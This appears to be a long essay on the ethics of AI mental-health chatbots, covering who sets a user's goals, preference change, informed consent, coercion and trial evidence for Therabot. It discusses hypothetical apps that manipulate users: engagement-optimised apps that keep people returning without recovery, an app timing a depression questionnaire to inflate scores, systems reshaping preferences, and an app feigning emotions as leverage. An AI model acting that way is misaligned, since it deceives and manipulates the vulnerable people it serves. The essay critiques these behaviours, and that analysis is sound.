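Miller concludes that counselling in equipoise draws on motivational interviewing (MI) but isn't MI, because MI requires a change goal. Rosengren (2012), in *Splitting Hairs or Parsing Concepts, Fuzzy Thinking or Fuzzy Categories*, replies that a practitioner can do MI with no aim beyond helping the client resolve ambivalence. He imagines practice on a scale from equipoise to direction. Whether to call it MI matters little, as Miller himself says, but a developer could use the scale to decide how directional a chatbot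 should be on each topic. The chatbot could be neutral about having children and directional about drunk driving, and the company could publish its setting for each topic.

### Writing the goal into software

Imagine that Owen has been depressed since he lost his job. He drinks three or four large whiskies every night, wakes before dawn and cannot get back to sleep. He tells a mental health app that he just wants to sleep better.

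The app could begin with agenda mapping, one way to settle the agenda. SAMHSA (2023), the US agency for substance use and mental health services, places it in MI's focusing process. The app shows Owen several topics, such as sleep, mood, alcohol and money, and some blank spaces. He chooses sleep and writes "my son" in one of the blanks. The blanks matter because whoever writes a menu limits what people can ask for. In the addiction programme that *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* evaluates, staff give participants a menu, ask them to choose two goals, and help them make each one specific. According to *A Longitudinal Goal Setting Model for Addressing Complex Personal Problems*, some apps present goals only implicitly, as suggested activities such as taking a walk or decluttering. A user can then end up working towards a goal they never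 chose.

Goal attainment scaling, which began in mental health treatment in 1968, then turns the goal into a measure. It scores each goal from −2 (the most unfavourable outcome) to +2 (the most favourable), with 0 as the expected outcome. *Use of a Health Advocacy Model for Survivors of Interpersonal Violence* gives the example of finding a regular doctor, where −2 means relying on the emergency room and +2 means having a doctor and attending at least one appointment. For Owen, −2 might mean no full nights of sleep a week, 0 might mean three nights and +2 might mean six.

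Whoever sets the zero point, and the weights when there are several goals, decides what counts as success. Suppose the app adds a drinking goal, and after a month Owen scores +1 on sleep and −1 on drinking. The standard formula combines the weighted scores so that 50 means "as expected". With equal weights he gets 50. If sleep counts three times as much as drinking he gets about 56, and if drinking counts three times as much he gets about 44. The same month can count as a success or a failure, depending on whose priorities the app uses. One safeguard is to let the person set the weights before treatment begins. In the trial of digital diet and exercise support reported in *Goal Setting and Attainment in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, participants rated the importance of their own goals before researchers assigned them to a group. Another safeguard is to have the patient and a clinician write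 the goals together. *Supporting Goal-Oriented Primary Health Care for Seniors with Complex Care Needs* describes a phone app that uses this approach and then prompts the patient for progress updates.

Even with a goal on record, a therapist and patient may disagree about how to reach it. Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, divides their collaboration into agreement on goals, assignment of tasks, and a bond. He expected a task to work better the more vividly the therapist links it to the patient's own sense of what is wrong. Owen may ignore the app if it asks him to log his drinks because alcohol is bad for him, but if it asks him to log drinks and waking times side by side, he can see how the diary relates to his request. Bordin also notes that therapists define which goals they are willing to collaborate on. Choosing the goal is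 therefore partly a negotiation, and a therapist or an app may decline a goal without replacing it with another.

Researchers use questionnaires to measure this agreement in software. *Waiting for a digital therapist* quotes one item: "I trust the app to guide me towards my personal goals". According to *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, early evidence suggests that agreement on goals and tasks predicts results in digital treatment better than the bond does. But the item measures what Owen believes about the app, and he could strongly agree with it while the app worked towards something else.

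### Who sets Owen's goal?

If Owen chooses the goal, the app works on his sleep and raises drinking only as a possible cause of the problem. It asks permission to tell him that alcohol can help people fall asleep but tends to disturb the second half of the night, and it suggests that he compare nights after two whiskies with nights after four. If he isn't interested, it drops the subject and suggests something else, such as getting up at the same time every day.

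A clinician might suspect that Owen's depression and whisky drinking make each other worse and that both spoil his sleep. She would also know that someone who drinks heavily every day should not stop suddenly without medical advice, because withdrawal can be dangerous. Her version of the app would screen for withdrawal risk, schedule activities to lift his mood and steer him towards drinking less. The warrant for this is strong. But Owen has authorized help only with sleep, so she should propose the wider plan to him rather than let the app pursue it without his agreement.

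Suppose the goal comes from an insurer whose payment depends on a depression score. Outcome-based Medicare payment may create a similar incentive. A common questionnaire, the PHQ-9, has nine questions worth up to three points each, including one about sleep but none about alcohol. The app would focus on sleep, energy and appetite, and mentioning whisky would not serve its goal unless Owen's drinking was keeping his score high. It might also learn to send the questionnaire after a good weekend. Owen could still benefit considerably if the questionnaire covered his problems.

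A developer paid by retention needs Owen to keep coming back and would lose a customer if he recovered fully. Its app might offer him a soothing conversation every night at eleven, remember his son's name and never press him about anything he might resent. It would help him enough to be worth opening. Experiments on models trained for user approval give reason to take seriously the danger that such an app would keep him coming back without helping him recover fully.

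On the first evening Owen might not be able to tell these four versions apart, since all of them would ask kindly about his sleep. The differences would show once he was sleeping well. An app working for him would ask whether he was finished. The clinician's would ask whether he wanted to talk about his mood or his drinking, the insurer's would stop following up once the score had fallen, and the developer's would bring up a new topic. A regulator could test for this by giving an app simulated users who get better.

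Owen has the best claim to choose the goal, because he lives with the result and knows things about his life that nobody else does. A clinician may propose a different goal and refuse to help with a harmful one. An insurer may decide what it will pay for, but that does not entitle it to change the goal of the conversation without telling him. The exception is danger to other people. If Owen drove his son to school while still drunk from the night before, his preference for talking only about sleep would no longer be enough to decide the goal.

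### When treatment changes what the person wants

So far Owen has known what he wants, and the app has either helped him get it or not. But treatment can change what people want. Suppose that in March Owen values his solitary evenings and finds people who join choirs a bit ridiculous. He agrees to let the app treat his depression, and it nudges him to spend time with other people. By September he sings in a choir every Thursday, no longer enjoys drinking alone, and says he is glad the app persisted.

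Owen's gratitude doesn't prove that the nudging was justified, because the nudging helped produce it. An app that had talked him into dropping his friends and spending every evening with it might also have left him saying he was glad. Later regret is better evidence than later approval, because if he still objects after months of influence that made him more likely to approve, something has probably gone wrong.

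*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem mathematically. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the situation changes and the system receives a reward. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The usual model has a single, fixed reward function, but the paper uses a separate one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state includes everything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. A decision problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

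In one of their examples, an AI personal trainer finds a tired woman scrolling through her phone on the couch. It can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energized, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. Her tired self gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Her energized self gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone, even for times when she is tired. Over two stages, the totals are:

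| Plan | Scored by her tired self | Scored by her energized self | Each stage scored by the self present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge her both times | −200 | +200 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Leave her alone both times | +20 | −200 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

If her starting self decides, the trainer should leave her alone. If her final self decides, the trainer should nudge her, because the self produced by nudging scores that plan at 200, while the self produced by leaving her alone scores being left alone at only 20. This second approach relies on retrospective approval, which Carroll and colleagues warn gives a system carte blanche to influence people. Scoring each stage by the self present at the time narrowly favours leaving her alone. Over three stages, however, it favours nudging by 100 to 30, although she objects to the first nudge as strongly as before. The calculations also assume that a point means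 the same to both selves, which nobody knows how to check.

Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a system that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want to see any conspiracy theories until the system converts him, after which they are all he wants to see. Most people would approve of the trainer and be appalled by what happens to Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the scores can't get both right. A defender of the trainer has to appeal to something else, such as whether the person's new beliefs are true.

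The paper compares eight rules for choosing between selves and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every reachable self thinks it at least as good as inaction. Under that rule, the trainer leaves the woman on the couch. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) calls this too conservative, since AI systems will influence people anyway. It proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences and requiring that the person, looking back, does not reject what happened. Later approval is then necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. A cap on the size of the shift is less convincing, because recovery from a long depression may change a person more than indoctrination would.

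Depression makes one part of the problem easier, because much of the March Owen's objection to the choir is a prediction that he'll hate it and nobody will want him there. Behavioural activation tests such predictions. If Owen changes his mind because he was wrong about the evening, the app has corrected a belief without overriding a value. The harder part is any disagreement that would remain if both selves had the facts. Owen might have predicted the evening perfectly and still thought a solitary life was better.

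### What could justify the change?

Owen could consent in advance to the direction of change. In March he might say that he doesn't want company but wishes he did. That wish matters, and it distinguishes him from Bob, who never asked to become a conspiracy theorist. But the person who consents cannot know what the new life will be like. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant serves this ambition and makes him a poet, but he then hates being one. Earlier consent also doesn't settle what to do when the person later objects. Another of their characters, Alice, asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders some. A modest answer is that earlier consent allows the system to remind people of what they said but not to overrule them. If Owen says he is staying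 in, the app can quote what he said in March once and then drop the subject.

Periodic review would reveal the problem in the unhappy poet's case but not in Bob's. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone whose preferences a system has locked in may simply confirm them at every check. The result also depends on who asks and when. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities. An app that asks Owen about his values at the end of a session may therefore be measuring its own effect. The paper suggests measuring values before the interaction, asking independently of the system, or asking again after a delay.

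A reversible change is easier to justify than a permanent one, but it is hard to know in advance which a conversation will produce. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and that the shifts were still there 14 days later. A two-week pause from the app may therefore be too short to show what Owen thinks without its influence. If a new value does last, it may be because he has made it his own or because the app influenced him deeply. It is easier to tell whether an action can be reversed. Owen can leave a choir whenever he likes, but he cannot easily undo selling his flat or cutting off his son. The app could avoid encouraging irreversible steps while his values are still changing.

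An outsider can assess the change without having been through it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, includes criteria for telling distorted values from genuine development. Signs of genuine development include pushing back, feeling relief or clarity, and reaching a view that fits one's deeper commitments. Signs of distortion include feeling "talked into" a position, resenting the AI, or adopting its view wholesale and later rejecting it. Most of the signs of distortion depend on the person having second thoughts, so an assessor who relied on them would miss the most successful manipulation. Outsiders also bring their own values, as the waitress does, so their assessment is more reliable when it is based on how the change happened rather than on whether they like the result.

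These safeguards have different weaknesses, so they work better together. In March, the app would record what Owen cares about and which changes he would welcome. He could stop at any time. In September, after the app had been silent for a couple of months, a nurse who had seen the March record would ask him what he now wants and why. If he said that the app had shown him what he really needed, she should keep asking. If he said that he had expected to be bored and lonely in a room full of strangers, and wasn't, he would be giving a reason he could have understood in March.

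## What must a person be told and agree to, and who decides when they cannot?

When the nurse asks Owen in September what he wants, she can compare his answer with what he agreed to in March. For an adult, that agreement is also what usually authorizes a therapist to go ahead. Ethicists call the agreement informed consent if the person understands what they are agreeing to, is able to decide and is free to refuse. With most adult users, understanding is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A fourteen-year-old, someone in crisis, or a driver whom a court has sent to treatment may also lack the ability to decide or the freedom to refuse.

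### What therapists have to tell people

Some licensing boards enforce the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA). A draft revision, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would require psychologists to explain in understandable language the nature and objectives of a service, its likely course, the fees, any third parties involved, who will see the information, and the limits of confidentiality. They would also have to leave time for questions. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when a task force was due to discuss it at APA's convention, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

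If a treatment has no generally recognized techniques, psychologists must also explain that it is still developing and describe the risks they can anticipate. Existing rules require them to mention alternative treatments in this situation, but the draft leaves that out. This would be a loss for people considering AI therapy, much of which is new enough to fall under the rule.

Therapists can follow these rules without explaining much about why therapy works, but Blease, Lilienfeld and Kelley (2016) argue in *Evidence-Based Practice and Psychological Treatments* that they should explain it. Much of the benefit may come from "common factors" that most therapies share, such as the therapist's empathy, the patient's expectations and a good working alliance. A patient who is told only that CBT corrects distorted thoughts therefore gets only part of the explanation. They also want therapists to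 mention possible harms. About 10 per cent of patients get worse after long-term therapy, although it is unclear how often the therapy is the cause. In a British survey, one in 20 patients reported lasting bad effects.

Some therapists object that a lot of information, especially about risks, could overwhelm people who are already anxious, and that patients can only understand therapy by taking part in it. *Sharing Clinical Notes in Psychotherapy* acknowledges both difficulties but argues that patients still need adequate information they can follow. The British trainees interviewed for *Attitudes About Informed Consent* had misgivings about the value of informed consent but generally agreed that clients should know what goes on in sessions.

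The wording of a consent form can influence what people think about a treatment. Blease and Kelley (2018), in *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions*, gave 507 Americans who had never had therapy a story about a depressed person whose doctor recommends CBT. Some read a standard description of CBT, some read one that also covered the factors common to different therapies, such as empathy, and the rest read no description. Those who read about the common factors rated empathy as more important to the outcome, and CBT's own techniques as less important, than those who read the standard description. Ratings did not differ significantly between those who read the standard description and those who read none. The participants were not patients, so the experiment can't show whether a fuller description changes how well therapy works.

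The most important thing to disclose about motivational interviewing (MI) is the direction in which the counsellor will steer the client. Dana's counsellor could describe the service, the fees and the confidentiality rules without mentioning that she will dwell on Dana's reasons for drinking less. The UNC School of Medicine offers counsellors a script, but only for neutral counselling. In it, the counsellor tells the client that she wants to help explore the dilemma, that she will stay neutral until the client decides, and that the process may be uncomfortable. A counsellor who is not neutral owes the client at least as much disclosure. She could tell Dana, "I'd like to see you drink less, so I'll spend more time on your reasons for that than on your reasons for drinking. Tell me if I'm leaving something out." This takes about ten seconds, and the last sentence gives Dana a way to object.

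### What AI adds

Ethicists writing about AI therapists have paid more attention to privacy than to influence. Of the 101 articles in Rahsepar Meadi's review, 62 discuss privacy, 24 discuss deception or the tendency to treat software as human, and only 12 discuss autonomy. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that consent procedures do not account for AI's "invisible influence" on counselling.

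A notice that did account for it could still be short. Owen's app might show him this before the first conversation:

> You are talking to software, and no clinician reads the conversation as it happens. You asked for help with sleep, so the app will work on that and ask before it raises anything else. It will repeat some of your answers more than others, mostly those that favour changing your evenings. Your insurer pays for the app and receives a monthly sleep score, but not your words. Our safety staff can read conversations that the software flags. If an update changes what the app steers you towards, we will ask for your agreement again.

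Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Disclosure is less simple when a human and a machine share the work, because the client needs to know who or what is choosing the words. Steigerwald and colleagues describe HAILEY, a tool that suggests wording to volunteers on a peer-support platform. In a trial with 300 volunteers, it made their messages 19.6 per cent more empathetic. Another tool, CARE, suggests motivational interviewing responses to peer counsellors in practice chats. If counsellors used such a tool with real clients, software could steer a client who believed, correctly, that they were talking to a person.

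Owen also needs to know who set the goal. APA's draft distinguishes people who arrange a service for themselves from "third-party clients", such as courts and businesses, which arrange a service that someone else receives. Psychologists have to explain who has which role. An app that an insurer or employer pays for should do the same, since users may assume it works only for them.

Who reads the conversations matters because people may confide in a chatbot to avoid telling someone else. *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes interviews with 46 patients who used healthcare chatbots. Some preferred chatbots for sensitive subjects because they feared a doctor's judgement. Matthew DeCamp, one of the researchers, added that some patients do not want their care team to see these conversations, although the team would like to. Encryption only partly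 protects them. Steigerwald and colleagues point out that an AI system has to decrypt a message before it can answer, and that even a record of login times can reveal how often someone is in crisis.

Fixing a spelling mistake doesn't require users to consent again, but some updates do, and it takes some judgement to decide which. The developer could run the old and new versions through the same few hundred simulated conversations and compare the results. If the new version steers more people towards abstinence, or raises alcohol with people who only wanted help with sleep, users should have a chance to refuse it.

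### Does telling people spoil the effect?

A developer might agree with all this and still fear that a technique will stop working once users know about it. Whether it does seems to depend on what users learn.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which is about politics. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points with the label and instructions. The label probably had no effect because at least 98 per cent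 of every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

It is hard to say how much of that loss would carry over to therapy. Participants had not asked the campaign behind the chatbot for help, and the card revealed that the chatbot had been ordered to hide its purpose, which would make most people suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of revealing that order from the effect of disclosing the aim. Dana has agreed to talk about her drinking and is unlikely to be surprised that her counsellor wants her to drink less, so the loss would probably be smaller for her. Researchers could test this by including or omitting a sentence that discloses the aim at the start of a therapy chatbot's first session.

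Suppose that disclosure did halve a therapy chatbot's effect. The developer would then know that half the effect depended on users not knowing what the software was doing, and would find it difficult to claim that they had authorized that half. But disclosure might also have led some users to reject good advice out of suspicion, and their health would have suffered. The warrant for hidden influence could therefore be strong even though the influence was unauthorized.

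Labels that only identify a text as AI-written have weaker effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly among people who thought an AI had written them, people who thought a human expert had, and people who saw no label.

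Emotional support is a closer comparison with therapy. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice for a friend facing a break-up. GPT-4 wrote half of the advice and people wrote the rest, but the researchers labelled it as AI or human regardless of who wrote it. The label made no significant difference in a first experiment with 641 people. In a second, with 500 people and a reminder of the label on every page, advice labelled as AI scored 3.60 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.91 for advice labelled as human, and also scored lower for emotional empathy. But these raters did not need the advice themselves. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people received replies of their own. An AI label made them feel less heard, but the AI's replies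 were good enough to make up for this, so people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate.

People may care whether support comes from a human or an AI, even when the source does not change how well the support works. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to an upsetting situation, and the response came from the source they chose. They chose humans more often, but rated the responses higher when they chose AI. A company that hid the source would deny people that choice, even if its chatbot comforted them better.

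Research on nudges also suggests that disclosure does not weaken them. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour somewhat more than covert ones, and disclosure had no effect on other outcomes. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 Britons whether they consented to being nudged, then made a charitable donation the default for everyone. The default worked as well on people who had refused as on those who had consented, so asking permission did little to reduce its effect. If Owen tells his app to stop steering him, the app has to stop, because refusing may not make him any harder to influence.

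In an open-label placebo trial, researchers give people a pill or cream and tell them that it has no active ingredient. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 such trials with 4,648 participants. Earlier reviews that it discusses found moderate to large benefits for patients, though one found that open-label placebos worked better than no treatment but not better than usual care. Participants know which group they are in, so disappointment in the comparison group could account for some of the difference. Half of the 60 trials lasted a week or less.

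In most of these trials, people receive an encouraging explanation along with the placebo, for example that the body responds to placebos automatically. *How to Strengthen Patients' Meaning Response by an Ethical Informed Consent* argues similarly that in psychotherapy, a clear explanation of the treatment can make the therapist seem more competent and raise the patient's hopes, which tends to improve results. Behavioural activation already begins with such an explanation.

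### Why one click is not enough

Suppose Owen taps "I agree" and then talks to the app for twenty minutes every night. After six weeks he has spent fourteen hours with it, four more than he would spend in twelve fifty-minute sessions with a therapist. When he tapped the button, he did not know that he would discuss his son or that the app would suggest a choir. He also agreed to payment, data and influence with that one tap, and he had nobody to ask about them.

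Therapists cannot predict what will come up either, so Blease and colleagues describe consent as a process in which the therapist keeps explaining and the patient keeps saying how it is going. APA's draft calls consent "continuous and voluntary" and requires psychologists to provide updated information when circumstances change and, if relevant, seek fresh consent.

An app should ask for consent again whenever it takes on a new goal or funder, someone new will read the transcripts, or the model starts steering towards something different. It should also ask at fixed intervals, perhaps every six weeks, because its influence may drift gradually, with no single event to prompt a request. But people stop reading requests that come too often, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that repeated disclosures may lose their effect. A short question about one change is more likely to get a considered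 answer: "You came for help with sleep. Would you like to talk about your evenings alone as well?" If Owen says no, the app should not ask him again the next night.

Leaving should be at least as easy as joining. Owen should be able to stop in one step, without a message about how much he will be missed, and to delete what he has told the app. He might want to withdraw only part of his consent, by keeping the sleep diary but turning off the steering. If he is still depressed when he leaves, the app should show him once where else he can get help.

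### Children, crises and bad nights

Treating a child usually requires legal consent from a parent or guardian and assent from the child, which means the child agrees after an explanation they can understand. The APA follows this pattern in its draft and tells psychologists to protect the child's rights and welfare when the law does not require a parent's consent. Older children can sometimes consent alone. In England, since the 1985 Gillick case, a child under 16 can do so if they understand the proposed treatment well enough. American rules vary by state and treatment.

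A depressed 15-year-old may not have told her father that she is gay because she thinks he would throw her out. If a chatbot requires his permission, she will probably go without it or lie about her age. If he can read her conversations, she may be worse off than with no chatbot at all. Most of the young chatbot users in the survey by McBain and colleagues had told nobody that they used one. But secrecy also means that no adult will notice when the chatbot fails. Rahsepar Meadi describes a test in which someone posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot replied that this showed how much the user cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful".

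A sensible rule would tie the adult's role to how much influence the software has. Maya should not need anyone's permission to read about depression, try a breathing exercise or get the number of a helpline. But a responsible adult should agree to the software steering her towards a goal for weeks. This would normally be a parent, but a doctor or school counsellor could agree instead when telling the parent would be dangerous. That adult needs to know the goal and the method, and should be told about serious danger, but does not generally need to read the transcripts.

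Adults in crisis are presumed to have the capacity to decide for themselves. As Blease and colleagues explain, Britain's Mental Capacity Act of 2005 requires health professionals to show that a patient lacks it. Under the Act, people have capacity for a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate a choice. Being very upset or choosing badly does not prove that someone lacks capacity. If someone cannot decide in an emergency, clinicians may do what is immediately necessary in that person's interests.

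This exception permits a chatbot to do very little, because it cannot examine the person or stay with them, and someone desperate may agree to almost anything. The chatbot should therefore suspend its treatment goals, ask directly about danger and try to bring in a human. Twenty of the articles in Rahsepar Meadi's review discuss how chatbots would handle crises, and some propose that users give the software trusted relatives' contact details. Asking for these at the start is a good idea because Owen can choose his sister while he is calm and name anyone he never wants the app to contact.

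Many people can decide for themselves on some days but not on others. In Kusterbeck's article, the psychiatrist Juliet Edgcomb discusses informed consent for patients whose capacity fluctuates. She also discusses the tension when an AI system predicts suicide risk or relapse and triggers help that the patient rejects. Owen has a milder version of the problem every night, when after three whiskies he may agree to give up alcohol for ever or decide that treatment is pointless.

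Timing can solve much of this. The app could ask for consent and discuss new goals in the morning, and treat anything he agrees to late at night as provisional until he confirms it. But a late-night "stop" should take effect at once, because pausing a sleep programme until breakfast rarely does harm. If he seems to be in danger, the app can stop the programme and still tell him how to reach someone.

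### How much pressure, and on whose authority?

So far the app has mostly talked to Owen. Mental health services also put pressure on people who do not want treatment, and in 2008 the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked these pressures from mildest to strongest. Persuasion appeals to a person's reason. Interpersonal leverage uses their attachment to someone, such as a nurse they don't want to disappoint. An inducement is a reward offered for accepting treatment, and a threat is a warning that they will be made worse off if they refuse. Compulsion uses the law to treat them anyway.

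| Rung | What an app might do with Owen | Who would have to authorize it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Show him that he wakes earlier after four whiskies than after two | Owen |
| Interpersonal leverage | Tell him it will be disappointed if he drinks | Nobody could, if the statement is false |
| Inducement | Give him a £5 voucher for each week without alcohol | Owen and whoever pays |
| Threat | Warn him that it will report missed sessions to a court | The court, within its legal powers |
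| Compulsion | Alert people who can detain him | A legislature, with clinicians or officials making each decision |

Leverage is low on the ladder, but it suits software badly. A nurse who has known Owen for a year may honestly tell him that she will be sad to see him drinking again. Nobody has good grounds for thinking the app would be sad, so the same words from the app would work by misleading him. If he had agreed to such reminders, the app could honestly remind him of real people in his life, for instance by mentioning that he wanted to be awake for breakfast with his son.

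Szmukler and Appelbaum class a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than they are entitled to be, and as an inducement if it would not. An employer who gives £20 a month to staff who use a stress app is offering an inducement. Deducting £20 a month from the normal pay of staff who decline would be a threat, even though the difference between users and refusers is £20 either way. Staff may also sign up because they assume their manager can see who has not. The employer should therefore receive only totals, from groups large enough that no individual can be identified, and the app should explain this before anyone enrols.

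The law lets courts go further. Suppose the police catch Owen driving his son to school while still drunk from the night before, and a judge lets him complete an AI-delivered alcohol programme instead of serving a short jail term. This is an offer, however unpleasant, if the jail term would have been a lawful and fair punishment, but it is a threat if a prosecutor inflated the charge to get him into the programme. The judge's order can require Owen to take part, but it does not authorize the company to use whatever technique it likes or add its own goals.

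APA's draft requires psychologists to tell people in Owen's position that the work is mandatory, what it will involve, how confidential it is, and whether their access to the results is limited. An app should give the same information before the first question. What the app reports to the court matters most, because if the court can read what Owen types, he will quickly learn to produce change talk for the judge, and his answers will no longer reflect what he thinks. The court could instead receive his attendance record and any warnings of serious danger that Owen has been told the app will pass on.

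A court referral does not settle whether counselling should steer the client. The UNC School of Medicine's examples of clients whom a counsellor might think it wrong to steer include a woman in compulsory treatment after her third drink-driving conviction. Not steering Owen at all would be too cautious. His son was in the car, and the law already forbids what he did, so the app has good reason to steer him away from drinking before he drives. Neutrality makes more sense on whether he gives up alcohol altogether, unless the court has ordered abstinence.

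On the top rung, software should only pass information to people who have legal powers. Even then, if an app asks the police to check on Owen, they may take him to hospital against his will. The company should decide in advance when it will pass on information, tell users, and have a trained person review each case first unless waiting would put a life at risk.

### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

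Some people ask for pressure before they need it. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. Psychiatric patients can write an advance statement about how they want to be treated if they become ill. Most of these statements express preferences or refuse particular treatments, but a "Ulysses contract" authorizes other people to override what the patient says later. Dutch law provides for these contracts and requires a judge to approve the compulsory care that follows.

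Leila has bipolar disorder and has had two episodes of mania. Both times she began sleeping three hours a night, felt wonderful, stopped taking her lithium and spent most of her savings. Now that she is well, she writes down the warning signs with her psychiatrist: less than four hours' sleep on three nights running, plus any purchase above £500. If both appear, she wants an app to play her a video she recorded for herself, ring her sister, alert the psychiatrist and ask her bank to hold large payments for 48 hours. She adds that everyone should go ahead even if she objects.

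Leila has a better claim to bind her future self than the man in Parfit's story who wanted to be a poet and then hated it, because she has been manic twice and knows how she feels about it afterwards, whereas he had never lived the life he was choosing. Software can detect a third short night of sleep before her sister would, and it keeps enforcing Leila's earlier decision even when she is charming or furious. She may also find a payment delay she designed herself less humiliating than having her sister take away her bank card.

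False alarms are a serious objection. Suppose the app checks once a week, detects nine out of ten weeks of early mania, and wrongly raises the alarm in one in 20 healthy weeks. If Leila has one week of early mania a year, the app will produce on average 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be mistaken. For example, it might raise a false alarm if a neighbour's new puppy kept her awake in the same week that she bought a sofa.

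Leila could explain this to the app, but the central problem is whether the app should accept her explanation. If it does, she may talk her way out during a real episode, when she will be at her most persuasive. If it ignores whatever she says, she has no remedy when it is wrong. Her psychiatrist might also be fooled, but can see her, talk to her sister and answer for the decision to a court or a licensing board. Leila may also have changed her mind about the contract while she was well, and the app could mistake that for a symptom.

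How much the software enforces should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Two or three unnecessary payment delays a year are a nuisance that Leila might gladly accept, and she can still buy the sofa on Thursday. The app can play the video and ring her sister on the same terms. But no agreement between a customer and an app company can authorize admitting her to hospital against her will, and a system with so many false alarms should not set that in motion without a clinician who has spoken to her. So software may do somewhat more than remind people of what they once said, but only by taking steps that are quick to undo and that the person chose from experience.

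Leila should write the contract while she is well, with someone who can check that neither her family nor the company has pressed her into it. It should expire after a year unless she renews it. She should be able to cancel it at any time, but the cancellation should take effect after a delay of perhaps a week, so that she cannot end the contract on her third night of little sleep. After each alarm, she and her psychiatrist can look at what set it off. If it was buying the sofa, she can raise the spending limit to £1,000.

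## How good is the evidence that AI-delivered therapy helps the person?

The case for therapeutic persuasion depends largely on its expected benefit, because weeks of influence take up a person's time, reduce their privacy, and may keep them from something better. Leila's contract cannot make an app good at spotting mania, however carefully she writes it, and Owen's consent does not show that an app's steering will help him. The more pressure an app puts on someone, the more evidence its maker should have that it helps. A suggestion to go for a walk needs very little evidence, while a programme that Owen must complete to stay out of jail needs a lot.

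Several kinds of improvement would count as helping Owen. His score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, could fall. He could function better, such as by applying for jobs or getting his son to school on time. He could also reach his own goal of sleeping through the night. These don't always happen together, since someone can feel less miserable and still not leave the house. The improvement would also have to last after he stopped using the app and outweigh any harm, such as his depression getting worse while he put off seeing a doctor. Most trials of AI therapy measure little besides symptoms over a few weeks.

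### Therabot and the waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot trained on conversations written by experts. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

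The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the trial, reports that PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 6.13 points among Therabot users and 2.63 points on the waiting list after four weeks. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. For anxiety, the effect size was 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, so the average Therabot user did better than roughly 79 per cent of the people on the waiting list. For worries about weight, the effect size was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight.

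Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported a 51 per cent average reduction in depression symptoms among users of the chatbot Therabot. That figure compares users with themselves before the trial, so it includes improvement that would have happened anyway. Depression often lifts without treatment, and people tend to answer advertisements for treatment when they feel worst. Over the eight weeks, people on the waiting list improved more than half as much as Therabot users. Because the researchers assigned people at random, both groups should have improved by about the same amount without Therabot, so the remaining gap of 3.7 points is a fair estimate of how much more Therabot helped than waiting.

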